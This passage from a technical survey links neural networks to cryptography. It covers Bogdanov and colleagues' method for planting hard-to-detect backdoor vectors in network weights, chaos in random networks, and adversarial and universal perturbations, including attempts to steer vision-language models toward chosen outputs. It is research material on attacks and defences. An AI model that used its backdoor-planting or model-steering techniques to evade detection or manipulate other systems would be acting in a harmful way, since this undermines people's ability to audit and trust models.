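For example, let r = (0.5, 0.2, −1.1, 1.2), z = (1, −1, 1, 1) and b = 0. Then r·z is 0.4, so the method subtracts 0.1z from r. This gives a = (0.4, 0.3, −1.2, 1.1), and a·z is 0. In a long row, r·z is typically about √n, so each weight changes by only about 1/√n.

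For any input x, the trainer can now find another input, x + z, that gives nearly the same output, because A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is almost zero. Other people can see all the weights, but under the lattice assumption they cannot efficiently find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the trainer's advantage by dividing the largest output distance that is provably out of reach for everyone else by the distance that the trainer achieves. Leaving out constants and small factors, the theorem guarantees an advantage of at least

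2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · C/c)

For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the first layer alone gives a guarantee of about 10^27. Each leaky ReLU layer with the common slope of 0.01 can increase C/c by a factor of 100, so ten such layers can reduce the guarantee to about 10^7.

The theorem also limits how well anyone can detect the planting, even with unlimited computing power. A tester could find z by trying every possibility, but matrices without a planted vector contain equally good vectors by chance, so finding one would not prove that it was planted. The best possible test has an advantage of about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

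One efficient test gets close to this limit by adding up the squares of all the weights. In an unplanted matrix the expected sum is mn, and planting lowers it by about m. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the sum falls by about 100, but its standard deviation is about 1,400. The test therefore does only slightly better than random guessing, although cryptographers would normally want the advantage to be negligible.

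A trainer could use the planted vector z to cause false matches or to prove who made the network. To prove who made it, the trainer reveals z so that anyone can check that the network gives almost the same output for z as for the all-zero input. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, an earlier method by Goldwasser and colleagues for planting sensitivity-based examples was weaker, because in one of its versions people without the secret could efficiently find better examples than the trainer's.

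### How the planted vectors did in tests

Bogdanov and colleagues planted vectors in single-layer networks with 100 inputs and compared them with the vectors that three attacks could find. The table gives the length of Az, apparently divided by √n. The last column gives the advantage that the formula above guarantees for these sizes, again without constants.

| m | Planted z | Shortest column of A | "Cool" algorithm, best of 100 runs | "KernelRound" algorithm, best of 100 runs | Guaranteed advantage |
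|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^(−10) | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 32 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10^(−10) | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10^(−10) | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.2 |

The planted vectors beat the best attack by a factor of 200 to 400 million, but these tests used a much smaller κ than the theorem allows. For m = 10, the chance that an honest matrix contains any vector of +1s and −1s with κ = 10^(−10) is about 10^(−71). A tester who could try all 2^100 vectors would therefore recognise the planting. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails for very small κ. They think no efficient test could distinguish planted matrices from honest ones, but they leave the question open.

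If they had stayed within the range the theorem covers, the trainer would have had little or no advantage at these sizes. A guaranteed value below 1 means the theorem does not guarantee any advantage.

A planted vector that is too good is also easier to find. Bogdanov and colleagues tried LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, on networks with up to 50 inputs. With 10 inputs for every 3 outputs, it did not find the planted vector when κ was at least 10^(−m/3). They expect rounding errors to stop LLL beyond 50 inputs. This is a weak reason for confidence, because LLL can run in exact arithmetic and cryptographers use it on larger problems.

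For the network with m = 30, the planted vector is, by a rough estimate, about 200 times shorter than the other vectors LLL could return. In 100 dimensions, LLL can usually find a vector that is this much shorter than the others, so the planted vectors are probably easier to find than the table suggests.

Rounding the weights to 32 bits changes each one by around 10^(−8), which would obscure a planted value of 10^(−10) unless the trainer allowed for the rounding.

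Bogdanov and colleagues also trained a deeper network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing. Its first layer, which is random and frozen, turns 784 pixels into 256 numbers, and leaky ReLU layers follow. A simple classifier using the network's output embedding identified the type of clothing with about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The network can therefore learn something useful even with a frozen random layer.

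They then added a scaled-up copy of z to a picture of an ankle boot, and the embedding moved much less than the distance between two different boots. To keep the pixel values in range, they first had to make the pictures greyer, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. For this network, the formula gives an advantage of only about 0.02 even before counting the leaky layers, so the theorem guarantees nothing here either.

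Because z is a random pattern, adding it only covers the boot with speckle. A person would still see a boot, and engineers often want a network to ignore speckle. Behrmann and colleagues found second preimages that were more troubling, because they looked like different digits.

The network produces an embedding because the theorem does not cover classifiers. Reducing 256 numbers to ten class scores would require a compressing layer, which maps some different vectors to the same scores and so cannot be bi-Lipschitz.

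## Whether randomly initialised networks behave like random functions

A neural network's weights are drawn at random from a distribution before training. Whether the untrained network scrambles its inputs like a hash function depends mostly on its activation function. The easiest way to see why is to follow two inputs through the layers and track how similar they stay.

### What a layer does to the similarity of two inputs

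Take two input vectors x and x′ of equal length. Their correlation r is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for identical inputs and 0 for inputs at right angles. A neuron with random Gaussian weights w and no bias computes the totals z = w·x and z′ = w·x′. Over the random draw of w, these are two Gaussian numbers with correlation r. In a wide layer, an average over the neurons is close to an average over the weights. After the activation φ, the correlation of the two vectors is therefore about

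C(r) = E[φ(z)φ(z′)] / E[φ(z)²]

where the weights are scaled so that z and z′ have variance 1. The next layer applies the same map to C(r), and so on. For ReLU the map is

C(r) = [√(1 − r²) + r(π − arccos r)] / π

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, write the map for any activation as a power series:

C(r) = p₀ + p₁r + p₂r² + p₃r³ + …

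The coefficients are never negative and add up to 1. Each pₖ is the share of φ's mean square that comes from its component of degree k, with p₀ coming from its average value. ReLU has an average of 1/√(2π) and a mean square of 1/2, which gives p₀ = 1/π. Two unrelated inputs therefore have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer, because ReLU outputs are never negative.

An activation with an average of zero has p₀ = 0. One example is φ(z) = z/√2 + (z³ − 3z)/√12. Its linear and cubic components each contribute half of its mean square, so its map is (r + r³)/2.

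| Layers | ReLU, starting from 0 | (r + r³)/2, starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.01 |

Unlike the ReLU network, which gives unrelated inputs similar outputs, the other network makes the outputs of similar inputs look unrelated, which resembles avalanche. Suppose the input consists of 1,000 entries of +1 or −1, and we flip one of them. The correlation r between the original and changed inputs is 0.998. As they pass through the network, the gap between r and 1 roughly doubles at each layer while the gap is small, and after 15 layers r is below 0.01. If the network outputs only signs, each sign then changes with probability arccos(r)/π, or about 0.497. That would pass the 1% test used for HighwayHash.

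### Order and chaos

Physicists and machine-learning researchers worked out this behaviour in 2016, for reasons unrelated to cryptography. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied tanh networks with random weights and biases. Tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. They looked at the slope of the correlation map at r = 1,

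χ = σ² · E[φ′(z)²]

where σ² sets the variance of the weights and z now has whatever variance the signal settles at. If χ is below 1, nearby inputs move together from layer to layer, and the network is in the ordered phase. If χ is above 1, they move apart, and the network is in the chaotic phase. The map (r + r³)/2 has a slope of 2. ReLU has a slope of exactly 1, which is why its correlations creep towards 1 so slowly.

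Chaos alone does not make outputs independent. A bias adds the same number to a neuron's total for both inputs, which makes the two totals more correlated. In a chaotic tanh network with biases, correlations typically settle somewhere between 0 and 1, and this took about 20 layers in the cases Poole and colleagues simulated.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, connected the two phases to training. In the ordered phase, the difference between two inputs fades over about −1/ln χ layers, which is 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9. The size of the gradients is also multiplied by χ as they pass back through each layer, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. In tests on two standard image collections, networks trained well only if their depth was not much greater than the distance over which information survives. People who want to train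 a deep network therefore start it near the border between the phases, where a layer hardly changes how similar two inputs are, whereas a hash designer would want each layer to change this a lot.

The results above apply to infinitely wide networks. In a network of finite width, each layer multiplies the squared distance between two close inputs by a slightly random factor. If the factor is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average squared distance over many networks stays constant, but in most networks the squared distance shrinks by about 1% every two layers. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculated how much larger the weight variance has to be for a typical tanh network to preserve distances. At one common bias setting, the increase is about 8/N for width N. For N = 64, this formula gives 0.12, compared with 0.14 in simulations.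 In cryptographic terms, a differential averaged over many random networks can be quite different from the differential in a particular network.

### When outputs become nearly independent

Dunbar and Aaronson use the power series to work out exactly when a wide random network treats different inputs independently. Their networks have no biases, and the scale of the weights keeps the signal at a constant size. The inputs all have the same length, and no input is a multiple of another. As depth and width grow together at suitable rates, the outputs for any fixed set of such inputs approach independent Gaussian numbers if and only if the activation is nonlinear and has zero mean, meaning

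E[φ(z)] = 0 for a standard Gaussian z.

If the mean is zero, p₀ is 0 and the map sends 0 to 0. Its slope at 0 is p₁, which is below 1 for a nonlinear activation, so once the correlation is small, each additional layer shrinks it by at least a roughly constant factor. If the mean is not zero, the correlation settles at a positive value.

Tanh meets the condition, but ReLU and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models) do not. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU's output makes it meet the condition. With this shifted ReLU, a correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.87, 0.83, 0.78 and 0.72 over the first four layers.

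The independence is only approximate. Extra depth makes the correlation in the map exponentially small, but a network of finite width n also has a dependence of order 1/n that depth does not remove. Dunbar and Aaronson estimate that the width would have to grow exponentially with depth to make this term equally small. They also assume that the terms of order 1/n² behave reasonably.

Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019), in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*, had earlier proved a similar result for networks whose neurons output only +1 or −1, the sign of their total. The map is (2/π) arcsin r, which separates close inputs very quickly. Flipping one of 1,000 input entries lowers the correlation to 0.96 after one layer, then 0.82, 0.61 and 0.42. At a depth of order log n, the output bits for k different inputs, no two of them opposite, are within about

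k² · √(log n / n)

of k fair coin flips. For n = 10,000 and ignoring constants, this bound says something only for up to five inputs.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Dunbar and Aaronson wanted networks that behave randomly so that they could restate a conjecture about explanations. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes this precise for reversible circuits, whose gates can each be undone.

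The circuits take 3n bits to 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and if the circuit acted like a random permutation, each would have a chance of about 2^(−n) of producing such an output. The probability that none of them does is then

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

The conjecture states that there is an efficient checking program that accepts every circuit with this property when given a suitable short hint, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the hint. If 99% were replaced by 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Ordinary random circuits are unsuitable because deep ones mostly output the same bit whatever the input, much as deep ReLU networks map all inputs to similar outputs.

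In the version for networks, a tanh network of width n and depth of order log n takes n inputs of +1 or −1 and produces n numbers. The coincidence is that no input makes all the outputs negative. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether this version is true.

As stated, though, the property does not seem rare. There are 2^n inputs, and each has a chance of exactly 2^(−n) of giving all-negative outputs, so a network has one such input on average. If the outputs behave independently, about 1/e (37%) of networks have no such input. The checking program would have to accept all of these networks, far more than the 1% the conjecture allows. Requiring only half of the outputs to be negative would fix this, since the expected number of such inputs would then be 2^(n/2).

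The centre, a research group that studies how to explain the behaviour of AI systems, hopes that a network's weights contain the reason for anything surprising it does. Some evidence suggests that weights reveal more than running the network would. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating a random network's average output without running it on any input. The method starts with the input distribution and approximates each layer's distribution in turn, tracking how it differs from a Gaussian. For a network of width n, with fixed depth and small enough error ε, it takes time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for running the network on random inputs and averaging. On ReLU networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling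 did.

This does not settle the conjecture, because explaining an average over all inputs is much easier than explaining why no input behaves in a certain way. The method also depends on the network being shallow relative to its width. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* lists as an open problem how to match the accuracy of sampling when depth grows in proportion to width.

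### Why other measurements find simple functions

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Neural Redshift*, subtitled "Random Networks are not Random Functions". They gave random networks two-number inputs from a regular grid and treated the outputs as the pixels of a grey picture. They measured the picture's complexity by how much of it consists of high-frequency waves, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compresses.

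Almost all the ReLU networks produced smooth, simple pictures, regardless of depth or weight size. GELU networks behaved much the same. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, greater depth and larger weights made the pictures far more complex. Width made no difference.

These results mostly agree with the correlation maps. Larger weights push a tanh network further into the chaotic phase, whereas doubling all the weights and biases of a ReLU layer only doubles its output. Teney and colleagues also found that residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, keep the functions simple. These connections strengthen the linear part of the activation, and the linear part leaves correlations unchanged.

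The effect of normalisation on ReLU networks probably depends on whether it is applied before or after the ReLU. Teney and colleagues applied it before the ReLU and found that it keeps the networks simple. Das and colleagues used it after the ReLU in networks that became very hard to learn. Normalising after the ReLU subtracts the positive average of its output and so produces a zero-mean activation, while normalising before the ReLU leaves that average in place.

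The remaining disagreement comes from the choice of inputs and depth. Neighbouring points on a fine grid might have a correlation of 0.9999. Under the map (r + r³)/2, the gap of 0.0001 from perfect correlation grows to only about 0.0008 after three layers, so even a chaotic network of that depth has output that looks smooth at that scale. Dunbar and Aaronson fix the inputs and then increase the depth until any gap becomes large.

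Teney and colleagues also tested an untrained GPT-2. They started each sequence from one random token and repeatedly added the most likely next token until there were 100. The sequences were fairly repetitive and compressed well. Replacing GELU with tanh or sine made them more complex, and replacing it with ReLU made them simpler.

### Near-independence is not pseudorandomness

A pseudorandom function has to withstand a tester who chooses the queries and can make any polynomial number of them. Independence between pairs of outputs is a much weaker property. For example, take f(x) = Ax ⊕ b, where A is a random matrix of bits, b is a random string of bits and all arithmetic is modulo 2. The outputs for any two different inputs are perfectly independent. Yet

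f(x) ⊕ f(y) ⊕ f(z) = f(x ⊕ y ⊕ z)

always holds, so four queries expose the function.

Bias-free tanh networks have an even simpler flaw. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), negating the whole input negates every output. A tester therefore needs only two queries, x and −x, to distinguish such a network from a random function. Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem excludes such pairs, but a tester can still query them.

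The dependence of order 1/n also matters if the network has many outputs. Consider a sign network with 10,000 neurons in every layer, including the last. For a random function, the outputs for two unrelated inputs differ in 5,000 places, give or take 50. In the network, the two vectors entering the last layer already have a small accidental correlation. The layer passes on about 64% of it and adds fresh noise of its own. If V is the variance of the correlation after many layers, then

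V = 1/n + (2/π)² · V

which makes V about 1.68/n instead of 1/n. The outputs therefore differ in 5,000 places give or take about 65. A tester could usually notice this after a hundred or so pairs of queries, and adding layers would not help. This estimate follows from the recurrence that Das and colleagues analysed, though they did not use it in this way.

A single output bit gives the tester less information, but shallow networks are still predictable. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable*, proved that random networks of constant depth are close to polynomials of constant degree. An algorithm can therefore learn them from examples in polynomial time, up to any fixed error. Nobody can predict a random function on inputs outside the examples, so these networks are not pseudorandom. The proof gives no practical attack, because for a network with two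 hidden layers, its general bound reaches an error of 0.1 only with polynomials of degree above 10^24.

Deeper networks are harder to learn. Das and colleagues showed that the output of a sign network with h layers has a correlation of about 0.8^h with a linear function of the input, or about 0.1 at ten layers. If h is proportional to log n, the correlation shrinks only as a power of n, so a tester can still detect it with a polynomial number of queries.

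For depths that grow faster than log n, they proved that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn the network. These algorithms, which include most versions of gradient descent, can only use averages over random inputs, measured to limited precision. The proof does not cover other methods such as Gaussian elimination, which easily learns parity functions even though no efficient statistical-query algorithm can.

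Experiments fit the theory. Das and colleagues built random networks with 512 inputs, 50 neurons per layer and between 2 and 20 layers, then trained other networks on 10 million examples from each. The trained networks predicted the outputs of the shallowest random networks almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing on the deepest. Making the trained networks wider or deeper hardly changed these results.

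These experiments tested only gradient descent, and a tester would try other methods. Das and colleagues leave open whether deep random networks are cryptographic hash functions. Independent outputs would not settle that question either, since Benedetti and colleagues needed a separate argument, based on the overlap gap, to suggest that collisions in their perceptron are hard to find.

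## How trained networks respond to small input changes

A good block cipher has the avalanche property and no high-probability differentials. Some deep random networks come close to this, but trained networks behave very differently. An image classifier will nearly always still label a photo of a dog correctly after faint random noise is added, but equally faint noise can change the label if it is chosen carefully. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes these adversarial perturbations as easy to compute but unlikely to occur by chance unless they are large.

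### Why chosen changes have more effect than random ones

The difference appears even in a linear classifier. Suppose the input is a 28 × 28 picture of a handwritten digit, with 784 pixel values between about 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. If the score is positive, it classifies the digit as a 3. An attacker may raise or lower each pixel value by 0.03, which is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file. Each change moves the score by 0.003.

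If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by

0.003 × √784 ≈ 0.08

If the attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight and raises the others, all the effects add up:

0.003 × 784 ≈ 2.35

For a picture with a score of 1, the chosen change easily reverses the answer, while a random change has less than a 1 in 10^30 chance of doing so. With n inputs, the chosen change has √n times the effect of a typical random one, which is 28 times here and about 388 times for a colour photo with 224 × 224 pixels and three values per pixel.

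Within a linear region of a ReLU network, the same calculation applies with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient ∇F(x) lists how fast the score F rises with each input. For any change δ that stays within the region,

F(x + δ) = F(x) + ∇F(x) · δ

If each input can change by at most ε, the score falls most when every input shifts by ε in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient entry. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the entries' absolute values.

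The gradient-based prediction fails once units switch on or off. The neuron with weights (2, −1, 3) and bias 1 outputs 5 for the input (1, 4, 2). Shifting each input by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the output by 6ε until it reaches zero at ε = 5/6. At ε = 1, the predicted output is −1, but the actual output is 0. The gradient there is also zero, so an attacker can no longer use it to choose how to change the input.

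In a deep network, even a tiny change to the input can switch some units on or off, so attackers usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list results for four image classifiers trained to resist such attacks. No input value could change by more than 4/255. On the least robust classifier, a 100-step gradient attack left 46.5% of the test images correctly classified, and AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, left 42.2%. On the other three, the two figures differed by at most 2.5 percentage points. The gradient attack therefore found most, but not all, of the harmful changes that AutoAttack found.

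Ordinary networks fail under much smaller changes. Brau and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes. For one picture, a standard network's highest score exceeded the runner-up by 10.2, but a change of Euclidean length about 0.07 was enough to reduce this margin to zero. Spread evenly over all 3,072 input values, that change would move each by about a third of one brightness step. By the √n rule, a random change would need to be about 55 times as long, or roughly 18 steps per value, to have the same typical effect.

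### One change for most images

The attacks above compute a new change for every image. A differential in a cipher is more general, because the same input difference works on many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found changes of this kind for image classifiers. They looked for a single pattern v, with no value larger than 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, that makes the fooling rate

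Pr[ label(x + v) ≠ label(x) ]

as high as possible for a random photo x.

"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2017) uses 10,000 training photos to build v, a single small change meant to alter the label a network gives to most photos. Whenever the current v fails to change a photo's label, the method calculates the smallest extra change that would do so, adds it to v, and trims v back to the size limit. The paper then tests v on 50,000 other photos, both on the network used to build it and on five others.

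| Network used to compute v | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |

A pattern computed from only 500 photos, one for every two categories, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels when added to photos. Going through the photos in a different order produced another pattern, nearly at right angles to the first. A network has many such patterns, which makes them hard to remove. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on photos with ten of these patterns added, but a newly computed pattern still fooled it 76.2% of the time.

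One likely reason a single pattern works so widely is that the gradients at different images share directions. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a method that builds the pattern v from the input directions that a network's layers stretch the most. The method achieves fairly high fooling rates using only a few images.

Later methods are stronger. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports an average fooling rate of 95.9% on five older convolutional networks, compared with 82.5% for the 2016 method. Patterns computed on a vision transformer changed 54.6% of labels on average in these networks. When a diffusion model cleaned the images before classification, the new method's rate fell to 39.7%. Two weaker attacks scored 37.8% against this defence, so the cleaning itself may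 have caused many of the label changes.

### Vision-language models and text

CLIP models place images and captions in a shared space, and many vision-language models use a CLIP network to process images. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) optimised one pattern, with a limit of 12/255, against a pool of 64 CLIP image networks and tested it on nine others. On average, it removed 75.6% of their accuracy at sorting images into named categories, compared with 48.4% for a pattern optimised on a single network. The pattern from the pool also reduced the caption and answer scores of four vision-language models by between 4% and 67%.

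Attackers find it much harder to control what a model answers than to change its answer. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, tried to make four open vision-language models produce chosen content, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The answer changed in 66.4% of 6,615 comparisons, but any trace of the chosen content appeared in only 0.756%, and the exact words appeared in two cases. BLIP-2 accounted for a third of the comparisons and its answers never changed, although the pattern from Huang and colleagues cut its scores by more than half. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses an attack that needs gradients only from the part of the model that processes images, and also concludes that current models remain vulnerable.

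Words cannot change by tiny amounts, so the counterpart for text is a fixed phrase that an attacker adds to any input. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes such phrases for systems that answer questions about a passage. A phrase for "why" questions succeeded 31.6% of the time, or 37.4% when placed at the end of the passage. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), phrases meant to make positive film reviews look negative failed on some reviews, possibly because those reviews were overwhelmingly positive. The linear classifier behaves similarly, since a fixed shift reverses the sign of a score only if the score is small enough.

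### How far the comparison with a cipher holds

In a random function with 1,000 equally likely labels, any change to the input changes the label 99.9% of the time, so a high fooling rate alone does not make a universal perturbation an unusual differential. The unusual differentials in a trained network are the small random changes that nearly always leave the label unchanged. For functions of bits, average sensitivity measures this stability. Classifiers and perceptual hashes need such stability, but it would make a cipher insecure.

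Universal perturbations resemble the differentials used in cryptanalysis in that an attacker can compute one in advance and reuse it on new inputs. The output difference is also partly predictable. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that most altered photos received one of a few dominant labels, whereas a random function would spread them evenly across the labels.

Networks differ from ciphers in how the size of an input change affects predictability. The effect of changing one bit of a cipher's input should be no easier to predict than the effect of changing sixty. In a network, the smallest changes have the most predictable effects because they are the least likely to leave the linear region. Cryptanalysts mostly use differentials to find a secret key, while attackers who make small changes to a network's input usually want to cause a wrong answer, although second differences can also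 reveal the network's weights.

Cipher designers can often prove that the differentials they know how to analyse are improbable. In AES, a given nonzero input difference to an S-box produces a given output difference with probability at most 2^(−6). Any path of differences through four rounds involves at least 25 S-boxes with nonzero differences, so multiplying the probabilities gives at most 2^(−150) for any one path. A Lipschitz bound for a network similarly multiplies limits on how much each layer can amplify a change.

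### Lipschitz bounds and certified radii

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance r moves its list of scores by at most Lr. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most √2 · Lr. The label therefore cannot change as long as the input moves by less than

margin / (√2 · L)

This distance is called a certified radius. For example, with a margin of 3 and L = 10, the label is guaranteed not to change within a radius of 0.21. The guarantee covers every change of that size or smaller, including ones that no attack has tried, but the original label may be wrong.

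Computing the exact Lipschitz constant L is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, but often a very loose one. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. The bound is 10 × 10 = 100, but together the layers change nothing, so the true constant is 1. In a network with 56 layers, a constant of 1.5 per layer gives a bound of about 7 billion.

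A bound that applies only near a given input can be tighter. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reports that, in a test on fully connected networks, local bounds made the average certified radius 6.14 times as large as the simplest bound did. But even a perfect bound could not certify a radius much beyond 0.07 for the CIFAR-10 network above, because its label changes at about that distance.

Engineers therefore build networks with a small constant from the start. One way is to use orthogonal weight matrices, which only rotate or reflect their input and so preserve distances. If every layer has a constant of 1, the constant for the whole network is at most 1. Brau and colleagues found that a network with this bound had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same CIFAR-10 picture, more than three times the distance at which the standard network failed.

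This approach does not yet work well for transformers. Attention multiplies inputs by one another, so its output can change arbitrarily fast when the inputs are large, and no finite L bounds the rate of change for all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Randomised smoothing gets a guarantee out of a network's steadiness under random noise. It adds Gaussian noise of size σ to the input many times and returns the most common label. If the top two labels have probabilities p and q, the certified radius is

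(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p) − Ψ⁻¹(q))

where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The method works with any classifier, but each answer requires many runs of the network. The guarantee also holds only with high probability, since p and q are estimates.

### Certified and measured robustness in 2025 and 2026

The table compares certified accuracy, the share of images for which the label is both correct and guaranteed, with accuracy under AutoAttack. The length column gives the greatest Euclidean length of an allowed change. The ImageNet photos fall into 1,000 categories. The certified results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), whose largest network has about 2 billion parameters. The CIFAR-10 attack result is the best among the 186 models trained on adversarial examples that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026)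 compared.

| Images | Test | Limit on the change | Length | Accuracy without changes | Accuracy with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Certified (Hu and colleagues) | Length 36/255 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Certified (Hu and colleagues) | Length 108/255 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack (Bunzel) | 8/255 per value | 1.74 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | Certified (Hu and colleagues) | Length 36/255 | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
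| ImageNet | Certified (Hu and colleagues) | Length 1 | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | AutoAttack (Reznik and colleagues) | 4/255 per value | 6.1 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The certified radii are small. A length of 36/255 allows less than one brightness step per value if the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture. The attack results allow much larger changes, but they are not guarantees, because a better attack might lower them. They also don't cover every change of the length shown, since an attacker could concentrate the change on a few pixels. Huang and colleagues found that training CLIP networks on adversarial examples did not make them robust to other kinds of changes, such as visible patches.

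Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel found that, depending on the benchmark, they scored on average 3.5 to 17.5 points lower than ordinary models with the same or a similar design. Improving robustness further may also take far more computation. Brau and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 74% whose training took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. Extrapolating the trend suggests that reaching the expected ceiling of about 90% would take around 10^30 operations.

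Certificates can also fail because of software errors. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and others found flaws in one certification program that let it certify 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. A common method for estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. A proof about real numbers also may not hold for a program that rounds, as with the repaired AES network.

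### Why adversarial examples exist

One explanation is that in a space with many dimensions, even a small set of errors lies close to almost every point. For example, a classifier might be wrong on 0.1% of a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions. If the errors form a cap at one end, a typical point is only about 0.06 away from an error, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. No other arrangement of the errors makes the typical distance larger.

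However, photos are not spread evenly over a sphere. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises theorems showing that even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples if the data spread out widely enough over a high-dimensional cube, but that adversarial examples are avoidable if each class occupies a sufficiently small region. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

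In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer evidence for a different geometric explanation. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident that it showed a given class, such as a cat. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photos of a class. If the images a network assigns to a class fill this much of the space, every image is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, those whose classes had fewer dimensions were more robust.

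The correlation supports this account, but it does not show which property causes the other. The starting noise already varies in all 3,072 dimensions, so images that needed only small adjustments would still vary in nearly all of them. The high dimension may therefore partly reflect the fact that a small change can produce any label.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2015 that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, so many tiny effects add up, as in the digit example. A single step along the gradient often fools an ordinary network, which supports this explanation. But robust networks have just as many inputs and often the same kinds of units, so linearity makes large effects possible, but training determines how large the gradients are.

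A third explanation is that networks rely on patterns that help predict the label but that people do not notice and small changes can erase. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019 by slightly altering training images so that a network gave them the wrong labels, then training a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance. The altered patterns must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

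Other findings fit this explanation. Perturbations may transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns. Huang and colleagues found that their universal perturbations reflected the training data, and that those for networks trained on satellite images looked like satellite images. Robust networks may be less accurate because they have to give up some useful patterns, though they may simply face a harder task.

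A network can resist small input changes and still rely on different features from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images, on each of which two of four robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time. The overall average had to be near 50%, because whenever one network in a pair agreed with a person, the other did not. A fairer test used 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

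## Whether training can produce cryptographic functions

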